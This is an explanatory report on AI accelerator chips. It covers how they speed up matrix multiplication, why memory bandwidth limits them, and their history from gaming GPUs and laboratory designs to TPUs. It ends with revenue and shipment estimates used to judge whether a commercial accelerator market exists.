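# AI accelerator chips: from research prototypes to a commercial market, and what that means for the pace of AI progress

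## What an AI accelerator is, and what would count as a commercial market

An AI accelerator is a computer chip designed or adapted to run neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. The best known are Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for video games. Thousands of them work together in a large data centre. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls them the most important physical input to training and deploying AI systems.

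That importance raises two questions. One is whether these chips now trade in a commercial market, as cars or memory chips do. The other is what the answer implies for how fast AI capabilities grow. The questions are less related than one might expect, but both depend on how the chips work.

### Multiplying matrices

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, a number set during training, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. A layer that receives D numbers and has F units holds D × F weights. If B inputs are processed together, they form a matrix (a table of numbers) with B rows and D columns, and the layer multiplies it by the matrix of weights, which has D rows and F columns. This takes 2 × B × D × F operations, because each weight is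 used in one multiplication and one addition per input. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) uses the same counting rule.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, include steps other than matrix multiplication, but these involve little arithmetic. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) found that matrix multiplication made up 99.8 per cent of the operations in training one layer of BERT, a language model of that period.

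An ordinary processor (a CPU) has to run any program reasonably fast, so its designers spend much of the silicon on circuits that predict the next instruction, reorder work and keep recent data at hand. Matrix multiplication hardly needs these circuits, since its steps are the same every time. In Google's first TPU, in service since 2015, control circuits occupied only 2 per cent of the chip, while a grid of 65,536 small multipliers took up about a quarter and a store for intermediate results almost a third (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). The TPU had a peak speed of 92 trillion operations a second and a rated power of 75 watts, compared with 2.6 trillion and 145 watts for an 18-core Intel server processor of the time.

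Part of that gain came from lower numerical precision. The TPU worked with 8-bit whole numbers, and multiplying two can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication. Chip designers have relied on the same saving ever since. NVIDIA lists its current Rubin GPU at 4 quadrillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 quadrillion with 8-bit and 35 quadrillion with 4-bit. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from lower precision are gone, because there is little or no room to go below 4 bits.

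The rest of the advantage comes from keeping data close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Reading a number from a large on-chip memory uses much more power than multiplying it, so the TPU loads a block of weights into its grid and keeps it there while the inputs stream through. Each number is then used in many multiplications per read.

On Google's own services, the TPU ran about 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU and GPU it was tested against. The chip's designers did the testing, with the GPU's clock boost off and under response-time limits that badly hurt the GPU's performance, so the ratio applies to Google's 2015 workload and is a poor guide to how TPUs compare with GPUs in general.

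### When the multipliers stand idle

A chip reaches its peak speed only if data arrives in time. A large model's weights do not fit on the processor, so they sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory mounted beside it. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which HBM delivers data.

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues (2025), says Nvidia's H100, a GPU released in 2022, can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes from memory each second. The chip must therefore do about 295 operations on every byte it fetches to keep all its multipliers busy.

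Now take a chatbot, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and suppose that one of its weight matrices has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. That is 67 million weights, or 134 million bytes at two bytes each, and fetching them takes 40 microseconds. The arithmetic for one token is 134 million operations, which the H100 can finish in 0.14 microseconds. For more than 99 per cent of the time the multipliers do nothing. The remedy is to fetch the weights once and use them on many tokens, usually from many users:

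| Tokens processed together | Moving data (microseconds) | Arithmetic (microseconds) | Multipliers busy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.1 | 0.14 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 40.4 | 4.3 | 11% |
| 300 | 43.0 | 40.7 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 49.8 | 135.7 | 100% |

These numbers assume peak speeds and a perfect overlap between fetching and calculating. According to How To Scale Your Model, the H100 reaches 80 to 85 per cent of its stated peak in practice, even when memory isn't limiting it.

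Newer chips still have this problem. Rubin's memory delivers 19.2 trillion bytes a second, and the same calculation puts its break-even point at roughly 210 tokens with 16-bit weights and 455 with 8-bit weights, because switching to 8-bit more than quadruples the arithmetic speed but only halves the bytes. Larger batches also have a limit. For each user, a language model stores a record of the conversation so far, called the key-value cache, and reads it back for every new token. Users do not share this record, so each extra user adds data to move as well as arithmetic. The timing model in *RPEG* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, ignores the smaller operations during text generation because it assumes that moving the weights and cache takes most of the time.

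That is a modelling assumption, but old measurements support it. Memory bandwidth limited four of the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues ran on the first TPU. On average, the chip delivered 21.4 trillion operations a second of a possible 92 trillion, and it spent 43 per cent of its cycles waiting for weights. In the engineers' model, quadrupling the memory bandwidth tripled average performance, while quadrupling the clock speed had little effect.

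Training is less limited by memory because it normally processes large batches. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) reports that arithmetic generally limits the matrix multiplications in training, while memory mostly limits those in token-by-token generation. Even so, Ivanov and colleagues found that matrix multiplications made up 99.8 per cent of BERT's operations but only 61 per cent of its running time. The rest went on minor steps that do very little arithmetic per byte. By merging neighbouring steps and rearranging the data, they ran a BERT layer about 1.3 times as fast as general-purpose software on the same GPUs, and about 1.08 times as fast as DeepSpeed, the best hand-tuned version at the time.

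Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. Ivanov and colleagues cite 30 per cent for Megatron, a carefully tuned training program of the time. Utilisation can rise without new hardware, as their own speed-up shows.

### Kinds of chip, and ways of counting them

A GPU is a parallel processor that can be programmed for many kinds of work. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a custom chip for a narrow class of work; the first TPU, for example, had only about a dozen instructions. IEEE's *AI Accelerators* places the field-programmable gate array, whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after purchase, between the two.

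A merchant chip is one that outside customers can buy, like those Nvidia and AMD sell. Google built TPUs for its own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, treats Google as their only direct customer until 2026, when sales to outsiders such as the AI developer Anthropic begin. A custom chip can thus become a merchant chip without any change to its design. Google also rents out TPUs through its cloud service, which is harder to classify because outsiders pay for the computing but Google still owns the chips.

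Training fits a model's weights to data, and inference runs the finished model. A training run can last for weeks with nobody waiting on any one step, but inference usually has a deadline. Jouppi and colleagues tested a GPU on one Google service with a 7-millisecond deadline, and it could use only 37 per cent of its maximum throughput. In 2026 Google announced separate chips for the two jobs, the TPU 8t with more arithmetic capacity for training and the TPU 8i with more memory bandwidth for inference. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* states that either chip can do both jobs, so the reason for the split is efficiency.

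Because chips vary so much, they are usually counted in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips, so a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This unit leaves out memory bandwidth, which can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that act over many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A total may also cover either everything delivered so far (the installed stock) or only the capacity added in one period. Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, so its totals include some that are not yet running.

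### Five tests for a market

"Mature market" has no agreed definition. Business writers often use it for a market whose sales have stopped growing fast, but that definition would settle the question about growth before anyone had looked at the evidence. AI accelerators would not meet it, since Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024.

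Competition authorities define markets, though for a different purpose. When the European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a maker of software for managing GPUs, it found that Nvidia likely holds a dominant position in a global market for "discrete GPUs for use in datacentres", according to EU Reporter. The finding does not show how developed that market is, and the category excludes TPUs and Trainium.

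Five observable conditions are more useful.

1. Designers deliver chips in volume to outside customers. Announcements, engineering samples and chips for the designer's own data centres do not count. Cloud rental counts in part, because it proves outside demand for the computing but not for the chip as a product.
2. Suppliers disclose revenue from accelerators, year after year. A single large order may be a pilot project. Disclosure is uneven here: Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which reports its revenue from computing products, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium, and most of its 90 per cent intervals span a factor of about two.
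3. Buyers can choose among several suppliers for the same work. One seller may dominate and the test can still be met, provided that a customer could move a given model to another chip at a tolerable cost. That is largely a question of software. Competing designers may also share a bottleneck, as nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from the factories of one company, TSMC of Taiwan.
4. People other than the sellers measure performance. Nvidia advertises its Vera Rubin system at one-tenth of its predecessor's cost per million tokens, for a model and settings that Nvidia chose. A buyer needs something like InferenceX, a benchmark that runs the same tasks on different companies' chips. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes it as independent and reproducible, which is of course SemiAnalysis's own description.
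5. Firms enter and leave through ordinary capital markets. Founders raise money from investors who expect a return, and their companies later list shares, find a buyer or go bankrupt. Research grants or a rich parent company can pay for excellent chips without any of this happening.

None of the five criteria has a natural threshold, and counting how many are met would be misleading. A monopolist could have huge deliveries and steady revenue, so real alternatives and independent measurements are better evidence that buyers have a choice.

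### From spending to capability

For the second question the starting point is an identity. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations); a chip's speed is in FLOP/s, the number it does each second. For any training run:

compute = money spent on hardware time × FLOP per dollar at peak × utilisation

Epoch AI gives the H100's release price as $34,000. Running at its 16-bit peak for four years, one chip would perform about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3.7 × 10¹⁸ per dollar of its price. At that rate, and with Megatron's 30 per cent utilisation, a developer that spends $100 million on hardware time would get about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure would be lower because the price leaves out servers, networks, buildings and electricity.

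The three factors multiply, so their growth rates do too, but some factors can grow much more than others. Utilisation cannot pass 100 per cent, so a developer starting from 30 per cent can raise it by a little more than a factor of three in total. By Epoch AI's figures, performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years, or grown about 1.3 times a year. If the compute in the largest training runs grows much faster than that for long, most of the difference has to come from spending.

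Compute is only an input. What it achieves depends on algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. A training method that reaches the same level with half the compute is worth as much to a developer as twice the budget. Only experiments can establish how much more capable a model becomes with each doubling of compute, because this does not follow from the identity.

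No step in this chain requires a mature market. Google used TPUs in its own data centres without selling any, and a few rich companies could in principle expand their computing very quickly in the same way. A mature market also doesn't guarantee rapid progress. The market for personal-computer processors had paying customers, published accounts, rival suppliers and independent reviewers for decades, but the processors improved quickly in some years and barely got faster in others. Accounts, orders and company histories can therefore answer the first question, but answering the second requires measuring spending, price-performance, utilisation, algorithmic efficiency and what models can do as a result.

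## The historical record: from graphics cards and laboratory chips to products, 2009 to 2023

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took off on chips designed for video games. Chips designed for neural networks got most of their attention later, and many early designs never left the laboratory. This order of events bears on whether better chips caused the advances in AI or the advances brought in the money for better chips.

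### Graphics cards, 2009 to 2013

In 2009 convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights across an image, gave the best results at reading handwritten digits and detecting faces. Nobody knew whether they could handle high-resolution photographs, because training a large one on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks. Graphics cards of the time had several hundred processing cores, and Nvidia's CUDA software had let programmers use the company's cards for general calculation since 2007.

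Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*, used graphics cards to speed up two methods that learn from unlabelled data. For the deep belief network, an early kind of deep network trained layer by layer, they cut the training time of a four-layer model with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. On large networks the card was up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core processor, which was a modest baseline even then. The other method, sparse coding, ran 5 to 16 times as fast as before, but this gain came from both the card and a new algorithm they devised that split easily into parallel pieces.

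The slowness had shaped the research itself. According to Raina and colleagues, it forced people to work with smaller models or fewer training examples.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) kept the existing method almost unchanged, training plain, fully connected networks by backpropagation, the standard way since the 1980s to work out how to adjust each weight. They made the networks large, added distorted copies of the training images and ran everything on a graphics card, which performed the main training steps about 40 times as fast as a CPU. The error rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, fell to 0.35 per cent, the best result at that time.

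The best-known result came in 2012, in a contest to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network, now called AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, trained on 1.2 million labelled images. The team split the network between two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards because the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card was too little, and training took five to six days. Their entry failed to include the right label among its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The winning figure came from averaging the answers of seven networks, and a single network had an error rate of around 18 per cent. Krizhevsky and his co-authors expected that faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone would improve the results.

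Google took another route that year. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, spread one network with a billion connections over 1,000 ordinary machines and trained it for three days on frames from YouTube videos. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post from the week of the paper's presentation, put the cluster at 16,000 processor cores and credited the improvement to "throwing more computation at the problem". That explanation is too simple, because Le and colleagues enlarged the dataset, the model and the computing power together, so the experiment does not isolate the contribution of computing power. Their images measured 200 by 200 pixels, about 39 times as many pixels as the typical 32 by 32.

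Training a network this large also didn't require 1,000 machines. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) combined two approaches, "scaling out" to many machines and "scaling up" with GPUs, each with its own engineering difficulties. They linked a few GPU servers with fast connections and trained a billion-parameter network on three machines in a couple of days. With 16 machines they reached 11 billion parameters. The comparison is about the cost of training a network of a given size, and doesn't show whether the bigger network was any better at recognising things.

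None of the chips in these studies was designed for neural networks. Gamers had paid for the development of the GTX 580, and researchers could buy one in a shop. The 2012 breakthrough therefore happened before there was much of a market for AI accelerators.

### Designs for neural networks alone

Engineers had built neural-network hardware long before this. Lindsey and Lindblad surveyed it in 1995, and Misra and Saha reviewed two decades of such work in 2010. But after 2012, chip designers finally had a particular kind of network to build for, one that plainly worked.

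The best-known early design came from China. *DianNao* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2014) described a small accelerator that would carry out 452 billion operations a second, occupy 3 square millimetres of silicon and draw about half a watt. The team estimated that it would run about 118 times as fast as a conventional processor core with vector instructions and use about one twenty-first of the energy. They had not built a chip when they published these numbers. They took the speed from simulation, and the area and power from a layout, the detailed circuit drawing that a factory would work from. A layout gives decent estimates of size and power, but it can't prove that the chip works or that anybody can program it.

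In 2016, Vivienne Sze's group at MIT presented Eyeriss, a working chip designed to run inference with as little energy as possible, mainly by limiting data movement. It had 168 small processing units. The group still used AlexNet, a network from 2012, to test it, and the chip processed about 35 images a second at 278 milliwatts. Eyeriss was a research chip, made in small numbers to prove a point about circuit design.

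Other laboratories tried different ideas. At Stanford, one team designed a chip for compressed networks that skipped weights equal to zero, and another stacked memory on top of the processor. IBM used money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to make TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip (one that imitates the brain's neurons, usually by passing short electrical spikes between units). Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2020) write in *Survey of Machine Learning Accelerators* that people build such chips to demonstrate "the art of the possible", often in the hope of influencing companies or attracting venture capital. This worked for DianNao. Its team overlaps with the founders and engineers of Cambricon, whose accelerator design went into Huawei's Kirin smartphone chips.

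Jouppi and colleagues write that Google's first TPU, by contrast, began with an alarming projection in 2013. If people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run speech recognition with neural networks. Its engineers designed, built and installed the chip in 15 months, and it went into service in 2015. Google published the full study in 2017.

That study covered six applications, which accounted for 95 per cent of the neural-network inference in Google's data centres. Two were networks of fully connected layers, two were recurrent networks (which process text or speech in sequence) and two were convolutional. The study compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both of which Google was already using in the same data centres. The headline speed-up of 15 to 30 times averages very different results. Per chip,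 one convolutional network ran 71 times as fast on the TPU as on the Intel processor, and one recurrent network only 1.2 times as fast. The TPU performed about 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as the comparison chips.

Google made the comparison itself, and by the time it was published the K80 was no longer Nvidia's best product. Nvidia replied the same month that its newer P40 handled twice as many inferences as the TPU within a ten-millisecond limit, but Nvidia had as much interest in the result as Google did. Google's decision to build more generations of the TPU is stronger evidence of the chip's worth, because Google had every incentive to get its own costs right.

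### Tensor cores and rented TPUs

In May 2017 Nvidia announced the V100, a GPU with 640 tensor cores. A tensor core is a circuit that multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a third in one step. The programmable GPU now had specialised arithmetic circuits similar to the TPU's. Nvidia claimed a peak speed for this work of 120 trillion 16-bit operations a second, almost six times the 16-bit rate of the previous generation. Customers with existing CUDA programs could keep most of their software.

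Google's second-generation TPU, from the same year, could train networks as well as run them, unlike the first, which could only run them. In February 2018 Google began renting it to outsiders at $6.50 an hour for a board of four chips. This gave researchers their first real alternative to Nvidia, at least for models written in Google's TensorFlow software. The chips stayed in Google's data centres, and Google did not start selling them until years later.

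By early 2018, outside customers could buy a GPU with circuits for neural networks or rent a chip built only for neural networks. Each came from a different company, and whether the two products amounted to a market depends on which other companies were offering such chips.

### A census of accelerators

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the US Department of Defense, surveyed AI accelerators every year from 2019 to 2023 and again in 2025. Its researchers list chips, cards and whole systems with published figures for peak speed and power. They leave out anything companies tell them in confidence.

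The first edition, *Survey and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Accelerators* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2019), plotted about 55 entries. Roughly a third were research: six laboratory chips, including Eyeriss and four DianNao designs, and twelve academic experiments with reconfigurable chips (FPGAs). The entries at very low power were mostly university work. A year later, the corresponding list held ten chips, all from companies, although some had only been announced.

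Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Accelerator Survey and Trends*, dropped the research chips that had not found their way into commercial production, and Eyeriss and the DianNao family went with them. Only TrueNorth remained. By 2025 the surveyors gave a reason for the rule. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025), in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*, explain that, as more commercial accelerators appeared, research chips became less relevant to anyone choosing hardware for a project or a data centre. Between the two stands Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2023), *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) Update*, which came out in the first year of the boom in generative AI. Counting the entries gives this picture:

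| Edition | Entries listed | Research designs among them | The surveyors on the pace of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 55 | about 18 | an "explosion" of accelerators |
| 2020 | about 70 | 9 | new ones every month |
| 2021 | 80 | 2 (TrueNorth, as chip and as system) | slower than before |
| 2023 | at least 93 | excluded | steady |
| 2025 | 127 | excluded | many new ones in two years |

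The number of entries overstates the number of competitors, because one chip can be listed both as a card and as part of a server, and successful companies have several entries. In 2021 the 80 entries came from 47 companies, and in 2025 the 127 entries came from 49, if Intel and its subsidiary Habana count as one. Nvidia's entries rose from 15 to 29. Although the number of companies barely changed, 11 of those listed in 2021 were gone by 2025, and 13 others had joined.

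The surveys don't show how many of these chips a customer could buy, because a chip can be listed with a published peak speed and power figure whether or not it is for sale. The 2021 edition contains at least seven entries that their designers kept for their own data centres or products, namely four of Google's TPUs, Amazon's Inferentia, Microsoft's Brainwave and Tesla's driving computer. Others existed mainly as plans. The 2019 plot included two chips from Nervana, which Intel had bought in 2016, but neither had shipped. Reuther and colleagues reported a year later that Intel had halted Nervana's training chips in January 2020 and cut back its inference chips. Wave Computing, which had a card and a server on the 2019 plot, folded at about the same time. The 2020 entry for Cerebras, a startup that makes one giant chip out of a whole silicon wafer, was the surveyors' own estimate, based on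 a guessed clock speed and the assumption that all 400,000 cores worked on every cycle.

Published speeds could also far exceed what a buyer would get. Reuther and colleagues tested two small commercial devices. Google's Edge TPU performed 47 billion operations a second, compared with a reported 58.5 billion, and Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 performed 8.3 billion, compared with a reported 160 billion. The test put both at a disadvantage because the software accepted only one image at a time and reloaded the whole network for each. The devices also ran different versions of the test network. Even so, the nearly twentyfold gap for Intel's device is a good reason to be skeptical of published peak speeds.

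The surveys are more reliable as a record of what did not reach the market, since a company with a working product normally wants to publish its figures. Neuromorphic chips are the clearest case. The 2020 edition listed seven such projects, including a startup that was trying to build a processor out of living neurons. Another company, Eta Compute, had demonstrated a spiking chip but then released a more conventional one because it had decided that spiking networks were not ready for commercial use. In 2021 the surveyors set the category aside for lack of hard numbers. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2022), in *AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends*, found that one company, Innatera, had announced a commercial spiking processor but had not published its peak speed or power. They also judged memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on past current, to be very much in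 the research phase.

Developers of photonic chips, which calculate with light, made similar promises. By 2020, seven companies, including Intel, had announced work on optical processing. In 2022, several startups suggested that they would publish measurements by the end of the year. By 2025, Reuther and colleagues were still waiting for commercial accelerators from Lightmatter, Lightelligence and LightOn, though a German company, Q.ANT, had released one.

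Analog computing, in which a physical quantity such as a current stands for a number, did better, but only in a small part of the field. Analog chips from Mythic and AIStorm appear in the lists from year to year, and five of the 127 entries in the 2025 table are analog. All five are single chips, not data-centre cards. A related approach, doing the arithmetic inside the memory, had reached the mass market by 2020, with Syntiant's chip detecting the wake word in Amazon's Alexa products on less than 200 microwatts. For large models, every technology that sold in quantity was ordinary digital silicon.

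### Which caused which

The argument that hardware was the cause rests on how little else had changed by 2012. Backpropagation and convolutional networks were both more than twenty years old. Cireşan's team got a record result with a textbook method, using a large network, distorted images and a graphics card. Raina's team identified slow training as the obstacle before anyone had overcome it. Reuther and colleagues also say that recent advances in computing turned neural networks from a theory with a rich history into something people could apply. But they qualify the claim by crediting many of the advances "at least partly" to hardware, and they repeat that phrase in later editions.

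AlexNet's success in 2012 depended on more than fast graphics cards. It needed 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection that first appeared in 2009. With 60 million parameters, the network could easily have memorised a smaller set. Training also used dropout, a recent technique that switches off random units to discourage memorising, and it required CUDA and the fast convolution code that Krizhevsky wrote for it. Suitable graphics cards had been on sale for about five years by then, so if they had been enough, the result should have come sooner. Fast hardware looks necessary for what happened in 2012, but we can't conclude much more from the history because we can't observe the same years with slower cards.

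The evidence that AI created the demand for hardware is much stronger for the years after 2012. Google provides direct evidence: it had a neural network that was useful for voice search, projected what it would cost to run, and built a chip. The timing of the startups also fits. Companies told Reuther and colleagues that a first accelerator took three or four years of design, checking and software work, and later versions at least two or three, though Google took only 15 months. A company that began right after the ImageNet contest of 2012 would therefore have had a chip in late 2015 or 2016 at the earliest, and the number of new products in the 2019 and 2020 surveys suggests that many companies began around the middle of the decade.

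Part of this pattern recurred with generative AI. Reuther and colleagues observed that developers were training very large language models and image generators on "the very same accelerators" as more modest models, but using many more at once, connected by very fast networks. They otherwise found little change in the range of accelerators that year. The models that made AI famous with the general public did not need a new kind of chip, but their developers needed existing chips by the thousand, which a commercial supplier with factories behind it could provide and a university laboratory could not.

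Gaming hardware made the early results affordable, and those results attracted money that funded chips with more and more of their area devoted to neural networks. Hooker (2020) describes a possible drawback of this loop in *The Hardware Lottery*. In her account, a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Neural networks were held back for decades because computers were built for step-by-step programs, and they succeeded when graphics cards came along. She worries that specialised chips now make it more expensive to try anything else. One of her examples is capsule networks, a proposed alternative to standard convolutional networks, because some of their operations run poorly on accelerators tuned for large matrix multiplications.

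The objection that data and software also mattered does little to weaken her argument, because she counts software as part of the lottery, and a large dataset helps only those methods that someone can afford to train on it. It is harder to show that better ideas are going unused, because an idea that nobody has run at full scale has no results to compare.

In the Lincoln surveys, Reuther and colleagues estimate that changing the code takes seconds to minutes on a GPU, minutes on a chip like the TPU, and months on a custom chip with a fixed flow of data. They see few chips of this last kind, since most buyers want one machine that can run many models. They were also pleasantly surprised by the variety of competing commercial designs. Compared with the networks of 2012, recent large language models do more multiplication of a matrix by a single vector, which requires more memory bandwidth for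 the same arithmetic. A designer who had optimised a chip in 2016 for AlexNet's convolutions would have had to start designing another for these models.

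## Sales and shipment figures: who makes accelerators and who buys them

Company accounts and shipment estimates are better evidence than the Lincoln surveys of whether suppliers deliver to outside customers and regularly disclose revenue, which are the first two tests of a market. They also help with the third test, whether a buyer can choose among suppliers.

### What the suppliers report

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that, nearly as much as the $115.3 billion they brought in during the whole fiscal year to January 2025. Two fiscal years before that, they brought in $15 billion. Nvidia's quarterly figures, unlike its annual ones, are unaudited.

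The $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue includes sales of products other than accelerators. Networking equipment made up 15 to 20 per cent of data-centre revenue in recent years, according to Epoch AI, and the rest includes some ordinary processors, software and cloud services. If networking's share still holds, computing revenue was roughly $86 to 91 billion in the quarter.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) splits Nvidia's sales by type of customer. Hyperscale customers, which run the largest clouds and internet services, spent $60.1 billion, 71 per cent more than a year before. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises together spent $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year before. These growth rates imply that the hyperscale share fell from about 69 to 56 per cent in a year. The new hyperscale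 category seems wider than Nvidia's older ones, though. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia put its top five cloud and internet customers at slightly over half of data-centre revenue, and a drop from 69 per cent to that level in three months is hard to believe.

AMD is the second-largest maker of GPUs. Infobae's *AMD prevé ingresos de 17.000 millones de dólares en el cuarto trimestre* (2026) puts its third-quarter data-centre revenue at $8.5 billion, up 97 per cent from a year earlier. This includes both Instinct, its AI GPUs, and EPYC, its server processors, and AMD rarely discloses the split. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct brought in $1.7 to 2.4 billion of the $4.3 billion total a year earlier. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, says server sales have since more than doubled. If she meant all server processors, GPU revenue grew more slowly than the total and cannot have been much above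 $4.7 billion, about 5 per cent of the revenue from Nvidia's computing side.

Broadcom turns Google's overall architecture for a TPU into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Its AI chip revenue was $8.4 billion in the quarter to February 2026, more than double the year-earlier figure, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). In August Mint reported that Broadcom expected to sell $56 billion of AI chips over the year, about half of what Nvidia's data-centre business takes in a quarter. Broadcom's AI revenue includes networking chips, and its managers have put the share of accelerators at 65 to 70 per cent.

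These are sales between separate companies, but each customer gets a chip made to its own design that nobody else can order. The sales show that there is a commercial market for designing accelerators and bringing them to production, but they are only indirect evidence of a market for the accelerators themselves.

Google does not disclose how much it spends on TPUs or how many it receives. Amazon discloses more, but its figures are easy to misread. In April 2026 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the chips business had an annual run rate (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) of over $20 billion, in an earnings-call excerpt published by Amazon. In July the company raised the figure to over $25 billion, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026).

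In April Jassy also gave a much larger figure, about $50 billion, for what the run rate would be if the chips business were a separate company selling this year's output to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, and to others. This figure is higher mostly because a seller would book a chip's full price at once, while rental income arrives over several years, and because AWS would count as a paying customer. Mint's August article describes the $25 billion figure as the one for a standalone business, but in April Amazon used that description for the $50 billion figure.

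Outsiders cannot check either number. Amazon (2026) divides its third-quarter sales among North America, International and AWS, and does not report chip sales separately. The chip business also includes Graviton, an ordinary processor, so even the run rate overstates what Amazon earns from Trainium.

| Supplier | Figure | Kind of number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $107.6 billion, quarter to October 2026 | Company revenue, unaudited | GPUs, networking, some processors and software |
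| AMD | $8.5 billion, quarter to September 2026 | Company revenue, unaudited | AI GPUs and server processors |
| Broadcom | $8.4 billion, quarter to February 2026 | Company revenue, unaudited | Custom accelerators and networking chips |
| Google | $12–13 billion, 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | What Google paid Broadcom for TPUs |
| Amazon | over $25 billion a year, July 2026 | Run rate given by management | Trainium and Graviton |
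| Amazon | about $50 billion a year, April 2026 | Hypothetical | The same business, counting sales to AWS |

Nvidia clearly passes the first two tests. AMD also passes them, though the amount is less certain. Google and Amazon deliver very large numbers of chips, but so far mainly to themselves, and neither publishes accounts for these chips.

### From revenue to numbers of chips

For most chips, nobody outside the supplier knows how many it has sold, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from other evidence. For Nvidia, it starts with quarterly revenue from computing products, splits this among chip models using management's comments to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an average price. The prices come from press reports and analysts, and Epoch AI treats each as a range, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024. A program draws values from all the ranges thousands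 of times, and the spread of results gives the 90 per cent interval.

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave shipment figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. He said that, excluding China, the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for $100 billion, and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package as separate GPUs. Epoch AI's model had 4.3 million H100-class chips and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Blackwell estimate is about 15 per cent too low, a small error for a model that depends on leaked prices.

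The same method applies to AMD, but the starting figure is an estimate, based mainly on AMD's statement that its Instinct accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.

TPU shipments have to be estimated from Broadcom's revenue and the price of each chip. Broadcom had almost exactly $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its fiscal year 2025. About 65 per cent of that came from accelerators, and perhaps 90 per cent of the accelerator revenue came from Google, which gives nearly $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price by adding up the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then allowing for Broadcom's profit. A seventh-generation TPU costs Broadcom around $5,000 to make. With a gross margin of 60 per cent, that cost is 40 per cent of the price, so Google pays about $12,000 per chip.

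Each step in this estimate can be wrong. One semiconductor research firm put the price of the seventh-generation chip at $8,000, and at that price the same money would have bought 50% more chips. The mix of chip models matters even more, because at Epoch AI's median prices $12 billion buys either 2.9 million of the cheaper sixth-generation TPUs or 1 million of the seventh.

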